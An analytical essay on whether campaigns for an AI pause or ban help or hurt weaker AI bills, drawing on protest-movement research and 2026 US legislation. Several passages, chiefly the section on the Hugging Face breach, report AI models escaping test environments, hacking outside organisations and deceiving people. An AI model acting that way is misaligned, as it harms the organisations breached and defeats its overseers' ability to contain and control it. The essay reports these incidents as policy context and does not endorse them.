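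In *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences*, Amsalem and Zoizner ran conjoint experiments in which 2,006 Americans and 1,999 Israelis chose between invented candidates whose features varied at random. Being extreme reduced a candidate's support by 16 percentage points on average, and participants penalised extreme candidates from their own party too. They disliked both radical proposals and a dogmatic way of talking about them.

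The Overton window ends where positions become politically damaging, and the 16-point penalty is a rough measure of that damage. A legislator who sponsors an AI ban might face a similar penalty, while a colleague who sponsors an audit bill looks a little more reasonable and faces none. Voters who agree with the ban might penalise its sponsor less, but an average over many issues doesn't show how many such voters there are.

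### Which messages about AI move people?

Studies of public attitudes to AI have mostly tested messages rather than how one policy affects support for another. The largest such test covered here is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand AI regulation, and they argue that warning of extinction is a poor way to build that demand.

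In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and saw each message a little more than three times on average. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or do something similar.

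Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction, did worst overall. It ranked last or second to last among most groups of respondents, but fourth out of six among those aged 18 to 24.

This is bad news for a pause campaign that hopes to make voters care about AI by talking mainly about extinction. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the last-placed theme makes people more or less willing to act than no message would. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a single badly received line, about an AI therapist, lowered the average for mental health.

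Campaigners' messages are also separate from their demands. They could ask for a pause because of what AI may do to jobs, or ask for incident reports because of the risk of extinction. The low score for existential risk is therefore evidence against one way of arguing for a pause, but it doesn't show how people react to the pause itself.

The paper then proposes that campaigners mobilise people around everyday worries, which would make AI politically salient and create demand for broader safety measures. The survey didn't test that last step, and the paper's focus groups cast some doubt on it. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

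Events since then may have changed how people hear the larger warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show which lines they like.

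The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

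That fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people respond to concrete examples, and it suggests that their low ranking for existential risk may already be out of date. It is hard to say how much of the change came from the incident, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script and added a passage admitting how much the subject sounds like science fiction. Engagious describes no control group that heard the old script in August, and it doesn't give the number of participants or say who paid for the work.

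The policy results are more interesting for weaker measures. The script proposed six:

- government testing of AI systems for risks
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

In the first round, participants supported all six rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that holds for the wider public, moderate groups don't need people to be frightened in order to win support for these rules. A louder campaign about extinction would add few supporters, though it might make existing ones care more.

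Conservatives in the focus groups distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted these specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. Assimilation could therefore turn a conservative voter against a specific rule she likes, if she comes to see it as part of regulation in general. The list of rules included neither a pause nor a ban, so the focus groups can't show whether demanding one would have that effect.

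### How to test a pause demand directly

Researchers could test how a demand for a ban affects public support for a weaker AI law by taking one realistic bill, say on incident reporting, and randomly assigning people to four groups. The first would read only about the bill. Before reading about the bill, the second would read about a campaign to ban superintelligence, the third about a campaign for licensing, and the fourth the ban campaign's warnings about AI without the call for a ban. Without the fourth group, the researchers couldn't tell whether any change in support came from the demand or from the alarming facts that usually accompany it.

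Everyone would then say whether they would vote for the bill if the alternative were no law, how strict they thought it was, whether they supported a ban, and how much AI mattered to their vote. The pattern of answers would help to separate the explanations:

| What the demand does | How strict the bill seems | Support for a ban | Support for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Milder | Unchanged | Rises |
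| Assimilation | Stricter | Unchanged | Falls |
| Persuasion | Could go either way | Rises | Probably rises |

Some participants should wait a week or two between reading about the ban and answering questions about the bill, to address the problem Simpson and colleagues raise about doing both in quick succession. Others should read a statement from an opponent who calls the bill a first step towards the ban, and some of those should also see the bill's sponsors reject the ban. It would also help to present the ban to some people as an item on a list of policies and to others as a protest group's demand. That would directly test whether Simonovits's results differ from those of Simpson and colleagues because of how people encounter the extreme proposal.

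The sample would have to be large. If about half of people initially support the bill, an effect of 0.14 of a standard deviation is a change of about 7 percentage points, and the researchers would need roughly 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a change of 3 points, which could still matter to a nervous legislator, they would need about 4,400 in each. Including the delays and the opponent's statement would multiply the number of groups, so a sensible team would probably start with the bill alone, the ban and the warnings, and add the rest only if the demand for a ban made a difference.

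## What happened to moderate demands in other campaigns?

An experiment like that measures reactions over a few weeks at most. Real campaigns last for years and sometimes end in a law, but nobody assigns radical groups to movements at random. The campaigns that researchers have studied also differ in what made the radical group radical, and in what the researchers counted as success:

| Campaign | What was radical | Outcome |
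|---|---|---|
| US civil rights, 1952–1970 | Agenda and tactics | Money for moderate groups, and laws |
| Fossil fuel divestment, 2011–2015 | Agenda | Which policies newspapers discussed |
| Just Stop Oil, Britain, 2022–2025 | Tactics | Support for a moderate group, support for a policy, and government policy |
| Last Generation, Germany, 2022–2023 | Tactics | Attitudes to a moderate group in the press and among readers |
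| Opposition to US hydropower, 1987–2019 | Tactics | Regulators' decisions |
| Genetically modified crops, Europe, from the late 1990s | Agenda, and sometimes tactics | Law |

Divestment is the closest match to campaigns for an AI pause, because the demand was radical and the means were lawful.

### Who paid for the civil rights movement?

Haines's evidence about civil rights came from the financial accounts of seven organisations between 1952 and 1970. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan 1990), a review of his book, lists them from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. Haines looked at their outside income, such as gifts from churches, unions, foundations and companies. If radicals had caused a white backlash against the whole movement, moderates should have lost income as radicals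 became more prominent.

The outside income of moderate civil rights groups generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total outside income rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, income fell at the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and at the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income.

Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication for activists, overstates the evidence when it cites this study and calls the theory "fairly well demonstrated". Morgan points out that 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing. Even perfect accounts wouldn't rule out that donations rose simply because civil rights had become the biggest story in the country. Some of the moderates' later gains may also have come from donors who abandoned SNCC, which would help the moderates without increasing the movement's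 total funds.

Haines also credits radicals with helping to pass four laws, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. These laws met demands that moderate organisations had long made, and Congress passed them when many Black Americans seemed to be losing patience with gradual, legal methods. He argues that officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones.

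Morgan counts the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers among the radicals here, although neither is among the seven organisations whose income he studied. The Panthers can't have helped to pass these laws, because the party didn't exist until October 1966. The wider crisis of the early 1960s may well have helped, but it included peaceful marches as well as threats of violence, so it's hard to say how much the radicals contributed.

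### A radical demand made by lawful means

In 2012, the environmental activist Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in Rolling Stone. His organisation, 350.org, then mobilised students to press their universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. McKibben and 350.org wanted to eliminate the industry, whereas earlier campaigners had asked for limits on carbon across the economy without treating any one industry as the enemy.

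Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied the campaign's effects and describe their results in *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* (The Conversation). They collected about 42,000 articles on climate change published in 300 newspapers from 2011 to 2015 (University of Michigan News, *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*). Using text analysis software, they mapped the people and issues in the articles as a network and examined how it changed. They first looked for a rise in mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then at what happened in the rest of the debate (Vox, 2017).

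The fossil fuel divestment campaign had achieved little by its own financial measures after five years. Few institutions had sold their shares, and share prices had hardly moved. But discussion of divestment spread quickly, and previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax and a carbon budget, became more prominent in the debate. Business publications such as The Economist and Bloomberg began to use the terms "stranded assets" and "unburnable carbon", the idea that some fuel reserves must stay in the ground. These terms expressed radical ideas as financial risks, which investors, insurers and the Governor of the Bank of England could discuss without calling anyone a public enemy.

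This is encouraging for people who want an AI pause campaign to improve the chances of audits or incident reporting. However, an idea can become more prominent in newspapers without gaining supporters, and the United States still had no federal carbon tax when Schifeling and Hoffman wrote their article in 2017. The shift also had other causes. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, had published a report called *Unburnable Carbon* in 2011, a year before McKibben's article, and the approach of the 2015 Paris climate conference gave journalists another reason to write about carbon taxes.

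Schifeling and Hoffman add that a demand can be too extreme to have much effect. In the same articles, Naomi Klein's call to "shred capitalism" affected the debate far less than McKibben's divestment campaign did. Demands for a permanent ban on superintelligence might also have little effect, but this comparison alone is weak evidence for that, because Klein had written a book while McKibben had an organisation and students on many campuses.

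They also suggest that this indirect route is most useful when an issue is already polarised and direct demands meet fixed resistance. The conservatives and liberals in the Engagious focus groups supported the same six AI rules, so a pause campaign may face less deadlock than McKibben did.

### A week on the M25

Just Stop Oil's demand was much milder than its tactics. It wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, and the Labour Party, then in opposition, had a similar policy on oil and gas. But its activists blocked roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting.

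Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, learned in advance that activists would block the M25, the motorway around London, from 7 to 11 November 2022. So it had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

That rise is weak evidence by itself, because COP27, a UN climate conference, was taking place at the same time. Stronger evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The link is statistically significant (p = 0.007) but weak. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. If both figures use the survey's original scales, greater awareness would account for about 0.02 points of the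 0.06-point average rise in support.

Someone who followed climate news closely that fortnight might have heard more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to Friends of the Earth, without one causing the other. Social Change Lab replies that greater awareness wasn't linked to more support for climate policies, whereas one might expect such a link if general interest in the climate explained everything. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. The survey also included questions about both groups, which may have encouraged people to compare them.

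For anyone trying to pass a law, the main result is that the surveys found no clear link between increased awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies. Support for these policies rose between the surveys, which Social Change Lab attributes mostly to COP27. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more became slightly less supportive, if anything, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.19). As in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, a moderate group gained some goodwill, but this didn't extend to its policies. The surveys also found hints of polarisation, as policy support tended to fall among people who had never identified much with Friends of the Earth.

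### The "political wing of Just Stop Oil"

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined the group's whole campaign, from 2022 to March 2025, and found that it was extremely good at getting attention. In April 2023, newspapers gave more coverage to Just Stop Oil's small disruptive actions than to an Extinction Rebellion march in London that was at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. A pause campaign that relies on orderly marches is unlikely to get the same publicity.

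Some of the attention to Just Stop Oil extended to oil and gas licensing. After a surge in coverage of the group, the number of newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. But in a small survey of 250 people that July, 83% had heard of the group and only 17 people (about 7%) could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

Meanwhile, more people supported than opposed a ban on new licences in May 2023, but by July more people opposed it. Conservative ministers were using the group to attack Labour's policy, and Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

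Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments, rather than the protests, changed public opinion. They note that the change came mainly from Conservative voters, that ministers were also warning about dependence on Russian energy, and that most people didn't know the group's demand. But voters could have turned against Labour's policy without knowing the demand if they had learned to associate the policy with people who block roads. Ministers were trying to produce this kind of assimilation, and we can't tell from the polls how much of the drop it caused.

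Whatever the cause, the damage was temporary. By February 2025, supporters of a ban again outnumbered opponents, and Labour, by then in government, kept its policy. Just Stop Oil declared victory the next month and ended its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues say it's impossible to know whether the parties would have acted differently without Just Stop Oil. They conclude that the group was neither effective nor counterproductive on climate policy, but may have done some harm by giving the Conservative government a justification for stricter protest laws.

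AI campaigners who obey the law are unlikely to provoke new laws against protest, but their opponents could still call a party that supports AI audits "the political wing of PauseAI".

### Thirty days in the German press

Moderates may also get friendlier coverage, and German newspapers offer a long record of it. Fridays for Future, the moderate group in Germany, mostly held authorised demonstrations. From January 2022, Last Generation blocked roads without warning and vandalised buildings and artworks.

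Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to rate attitudes and anger in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from 2018 to 2023. They checked a sample of its ratings against human ones. They then asked whether coverage of Last Generation was followed by more favourable views of Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future itself was. For every ten extra articles in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable view changed as follows:

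| Where the view appeared | After articles on Fridays for Future | After articles on Last Generation |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Fell | Roughly unchanged |
| Comments, left-leaning outlet | Fell 10% | Rose 7% |
| Comments, right-leaning outlet | Rose 4% | Fell 5% |

News articles treated the moderates better after coverage of the radicals than after coverage of the moderates themselves, but only because repeated coverage of the moderates was followed by cooler treatment. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest this was due to fatigue. The radicals seem to have helped the moderates among left-wing commenters and hurt them among right-wing ones. The comments came from two outlets, Zeit and Welt, and people who comment on news articles are hardly typical voters. Still, the pattern should worry a moderate AI group that needs conservative votes.

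None of the gains lasted. Over the whole period, every 100 articles on the moderate Fridays for Future were associated with a 14% rise in the odds of a favourable view in the left-leaning comments, compared with 7% for every 100 on the radical Last Generation. Mayrhofer and colleagues call this a negative effect because coverage of the radicals helped less than coverage of the moderates.

Whether Last Generation's protests helped or hurt the moderates depends on what newspapers would otherwise have printed. If the protests took space from Fridays for Future, the moderates lost something. If the alternative was no article about climate protest, 7% is a gain, and the apparent benefit in news articles over 30 days disappears. The study doesn't show which alternative is right. Either way, a benefit that lasts about a month is of limited use to a bill that takes a year to pass, unless the protest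 comes just before a vote.

### Officials who can say no

Attitudes matter less when an official can refuse permission. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) studied licensing decisions for new US hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. Opponents, from environmentalists to fishing and hunting associations, used both radical tactics, such as protests, and moderate ones, such as formal objections. All of them wanted to stop the plants, so the study tests only the effect of their tactics.

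Combining protests with formal objections helped the opponents when regulators had a lot of freedom to interpret the law, and hurt them when regulators had little. Grandy and Hiatt argue that regulators with more freedom are more answerable to the public, so protests threaten their reputation and a formal objection gives them something they can act on. If this carries over to AI, protest might help moderates more when an agency is interpreting an audit law than when a legislature is voting on it.

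European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops also benefited from a system in which companies needed permission. Greenpeace, farmers and others campaigned against the crops in the late 1990s, and some activists tore up field trials. From late 1998, the European Union approved no new GM crops for more than five years. In June 1999, five governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004.

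So a strong measure came first, and accepting a weaker one was the condition for ending it. In the bargaining model, the industry's alternative to a deal was no approvals at all, which made labelling look like a small concession. We can't be sure that the block was necessary, since labelling was popular in its own right, but this is the best example here of a demand for a ban changing policy.

However, the conditions were unusually favourable because EU law already required approval before a company could sell a new GM crop. Governments opposed to GM crops only had to withhold that approval. In the United States, AI developers need no such approval to train a model, so a pause would require a new law or some other new restriction.

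*Go Mobilize*, charlieh943's Effective Altruism Forum post comparing the GM and AI protest movements, argues that AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotech firms did, so campaigns aimed directly at them are unlikely to stop development. On the other hand, many AI researchers are protesting, whereas people who worked in biotechnology didn't lead the GM protests. This could make warnings about AI more credible, but confrontational tactics might alienate sympathetic people inside the companies.

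### Which came first?

All these cases share a selection problem, because how well the moderates are doing may affect whether activists turn radical. Activists may turn radical because the moderates are losing. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe the disruptive climate groups as a response to doubts about whether the huge Fridays for Future marches had done anything to cut emissions. But the moderates' success may also radicalize a movement, by attracting ambitious people and encouraging them to ask for more.

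Suppose 100 movements have good prospects and 100 have poor ones. Moderates win their law in 60% of the movements with good prospects and 20% of those with poor prospects, whether or not radicals are present. If radical groups form in 30 of the movements with good prospects and 70 of those with poor prospects, moderates win in 32 of the 100 movements with radicals and 48 of the 100 without, so radicals appear to do serious harm. If radical groups instead form in 70 of the movements with good prospects and 30 of those with poor prospects, the results are reversed and radicals appear to help just as much.

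Public concern can also produce both the protest and the law. Berglund and colleagues cite research which found that protests by the US environmental, antinuclear and peace movements rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies. An alarming AI accident could bring recruits to a campaign for a ban and, at the same time, votes to an incident-reporting bill. Observers might later credit the campaign with passing the bill, even if concern about the accident had produced the votes.

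Writers can also choose who counts as radical after they know how a campaign turned out. In The Conversation's account of civil rights, Martin Luther King is the moderate whom Malcolm X made respectable, while in Social Change Lab's, King's organisation is one of the radical groups that brought money to the NAACP. Each account may be right about a different audience or year, but a theory is hard to refute if the radicals can be chosen afterwards.

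Campaigners need to know how much the radicals increased the law's chance of passing. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, charlieh943 tries to estimate the effect of protest in general, and suggests that protests made Kazakhstan's removal of its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely. These figures are informed guesses, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests.

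Researchers can get better evidence if they know about a protest in advance, as Social Change Lab did, or if they compare similar places where radicals were active to different degrees. For example, they could compare American states that consider similar AI bills. However, campaigners may choose to work in states where a bill already has a good chance, which would bias the comparison.

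## Have demands for a pause or a ban helped lesser AI laws?

Campaigners have been demanding a halt to advanced AI since March 2023, long enough for some weaker bills to follow. The first prominent demand was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose the pause if the companies refused. No leading company paused its training, and no government required it.

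People remember the letter for the pause, but it also asked for new AI regulators, audits, tracking of the most capable systems, and liability for the harm they cause. If it influenced later audit bills, that may be because it asked for audits rather than because it demanded a pause.

In November 2023, Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced an AI accountability bill. The timing is consistent with the letter having helped, but ChatGPT was also a year old by then, and a senator could worry about it without having read an open letter. The bill didn't pass. In September 2026, its sponsors were still revising it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

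The Future of Life Institute's next big demand is a slightly cleaner test because it asked for nothing weaker. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Seven weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The timing is not good evidence that the statement provoked the order, since the Senate had already rejected an attempt to block state AI laws in July, before the statement came out. Timing alone would also be poor evidence that the statement helped a later bill that its signatories liked.

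In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter of their own, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, a bill proposing a ban was introduced in Congress.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

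According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the permanent ban covers superintelligence and also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some existing systems might already qualify. A survey of bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation among the criteria, and OpenAI's models did that in July.

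The Standard reports that during the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune systems at or above 10^25 operations, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Products already on sale could apparently stay on sale, which would explain how Casar could promise that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT".

The pause has no end date. It would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules, so its length would depend partly on how quickly a president filled the posts. A president who disliked the pause would have a good reason to fill them quickly.

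Under the licensing system that would follow, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get federal approval before releasing it. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, they would also need a federal charter, and those that broke the ban could lose their charter and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders said he had modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

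The Act therefore contains every kind of strong measure: a permanent ban, a pause that works as a compute cap, and a licence once the pause ends. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that the Associated Press thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules.

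### Three weaker bills

| Bill | Main sponsors | Date in 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Introduced 23 July | Audits, incident reports and safety plans |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Introduced 23 July | A working way to shut a system down |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Announced 9 September | Federal standards for tracking and controlling AI agents |

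Each bill has a main sponsor from each party, whereas the ban's two sponsors both come from the left.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar Act, with stricter requirements for larger companies. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license outside organisations to assess developers, but the developers themselves would not need a licence. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a company's work on a model, or its internal use of one, if the activity presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power makes the bill almost a strong measure, but it still counts as a weaker one because a company may carry on unless the secretary finds such a risk.

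The Kill Switch Act works similarly. It would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder than either. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, write guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision.

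The House had made little progress with AI bills before it broke for the elections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### Checking the dates

The FRONTIER Act is older than its introduction date suggests. Its sponsors took it from a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, explains. Obernolte and Trahan had published that draft on 4 June, and it already included safety and audit duties. The dates rule out several explanations:

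| Weaker measure | Letter of 2023 or statement of 2025 | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Ban, announced 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit duties in the draft of 4 June | Possible cause | Too late | Too late |
| FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills, 23 July | Possible cause | Possible cause | Too late |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, 9 September | Possible cause | Possible cause | Possible cause |
| Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, 19 November | Possible cause | Possible cause | Possible cause |

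The Sanders-Casar Act can't have prompted the two most substantial weaker bills, unless its sponsors were privately discussing it with colleagues months before they announced it. *Pacing the Frontier* also came too late to influence the June draft. Even if it appeared before 23 July, legislators would have had little time to write a bill in response.

The earlier campaigns may have helped cause the June draft, but little connects them to it. Obernolte presented the draft as a response to the rapid advance of a "critical technology", and Trahan cited threats to national security, safety and jobs. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. So the draft's more immediate source was weaker laws that states had already adopted.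 If the pause campaigns helped, they may have done so indirectly, by helping those state laws or adding to public worry about AI.

The draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. A company that wanted one national rule instead of many state ones could support it for that reason, even if it didn't feel threatened by a pause.

### The Hugging Face breach

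In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later said the models had also accessed four other services. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes all these incidents.

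The breach is the best documented influence on the weaker bills that followed it. Gottheimer and Lawler cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley 2026) reports that after the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who had helped release the June draft, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act. He also pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September. That month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they too cited AI agents escaping controlled environments.

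The link to the Kill Switch Act is weaker. Scripps News notes that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI's disclosure. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one, because they may have started writing the bill earlier. The breach can't explain the audit duties in the June draft, though it may have encouraged Obernolte and Trahan to move those duties into a separate, smaller bill.

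The breach also helps to explain the demand for a ban, since Sanders' office cited the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents as the reason the country needed one. The same incidents therefore prompted both the demand for a ban and support for weaker measures. We would expect the two to rise together in the summer of 2026 even if the demand for a ban had no effect on the weaker bills.

Pause campaigners could still have influenced how legislators understood the breach. After three years of warnings that companies might lose control of AI, a legislator might see the incident as an early example of that danger rather than an ordinary hack. This is plausible, but in the Engagious focus groups the reverse seemed mainly true, with the breach making the warnings easier to believe.

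By mid-September, legislators had more reasons to act. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower progress. WLRN attributes the pressure on lawmakers to these two events, not to the Sanders-Casar announcement. Within days, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI safety and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. The proposed ban may have added to the urgency, but too much happened in those three weeks to work out its share from the dates alone.

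### Who compares the weaker bills with the ban?

Testimony from people inside Congress would be better evidence than dates. If a proposed ban makes an audit bill look moderate, the bill's sponsors can obviously argue that theirs is the more moderate option. None of the sponsors quoted in the coverage makes that argument, and no legislator or aide says that the ban made a weaker bill easier or harder to support.

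Trahan, by contrast, told CNN that the FRONTIER Act "doesn't work on the voluntary system" and would let the government step in if a model could cause a catastrophe. Comparing her bill with something weaker makes it look tougher. Her Republican partners presented it as restrained, but they too compared it with something other than a ban. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes them saying that it concentrates on the largest developers, and the sponsors say in their summary that it would avoid a patchwork of state rules. However, Obernolte and Franklin were speaking in July, before there was a ban to mention.

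Legislators also have reasons not to discuss any effect. A Republican sponsor who thanked Sanders for making his bill look moderate would link the bill to Sanders for voters who dislike the senator. A Democrat who blamed the proposed ban for her bill's difficulties would annoy colleagues whose votes she needs. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that the proposed ban made no difference.

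People outside Congress make the comparison more freely. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that had criticised the June draft for blocking state laws and falling short of what was needed. In September, according to Roll Call, he praised the ban's two sponsors for pressing Congress on the issue, but he declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". A moderate group would use a radical one in this way, crediting it for the attention while asking for less, but his remarks don't show that any legislator was persuaded.

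In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank sceptical of regulation, also prefers narrower legislation to a pause. But it credits the opportunity to the president's veto, not to demands for a pause. Talk of a pause hasn't removed Cato's objections to the weaker bills. It opposes giving officials broad power to shut down AI models, and both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would give them some power of that kind.

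There is also some sign of assimilation. On 14 September, Trump dismissed the AI executives' calls for a slowdown as a request for regulation that would drive their companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Someone who sees AI regulation this way may not care much about the difference between an audit and a ban. However, Trump was responding to the executives rather than to Sanders, and his administration had opposed stricter regulation well before either spoke.

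The weaker bills kept their Republican supporters while others demanded a ban. The FRONTIER Act had five original co-sponsors in July and 11, from both parties, by mid-November. Moran, the Republican behind the Kill Switch Act, became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. So the demand for a ban didn't noticeably drive Republicans away from these two bills, though we don't know how many more might have joined without it.

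### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By 1 December, they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will expire, so the sponsors of all four measures will have to introduce them again.

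Sanders and Casar said in September that their Act should be a top priority if Democrats won, Common Dreams reported, and Representative Ansari repeated the demand after the election. Democratic leaders can now hold hearings and votes on it. But Trump keeps his veto, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Just before the election, he told an interviewer, "I'll become Mr. Veto", adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

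Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted for the ban, it would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An audit bill would face the same veto, though it has Republican sponsors and might be part of one of those deals. Most bills need 60 senators to reach a final vote, so Democrats will usually need four Republicans.

In the bargaining model, the ban helps a weaker law only if the industry believes the ban might pass. The elections haven't made the ban much more likely to pass while Trump is president, but they may have made it more likely from 2029, when a Democratic president could sign what a Democratic Congress passed. A company that looks that far ahead has more reason to accept audits now than it had in October, provided it expects them to satisfy Congress.

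Two candidates in Michigan also won their elections while making strong demands. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat with a plan that builds on the Sanders-Casar Act. The plan would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. William Lawrence won a House seat after calling for a pause on AI development, though he built his campaign around opposition to local data centres. If the Overton window is the range of positions a politician can support and still win, it included a pause in at least those two contests. But both men ran in an extremely good year for Democrats, and they might have won by more without these positions.

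El-Sayed's plan also includes an independent safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches. He presents strong and weaker measures as parts of one programme, not as alternatives. That may win the weaker measures support from Democrats who like the whole plan, but it also gives opponents a reason to treat breach reporting as part of a ban.

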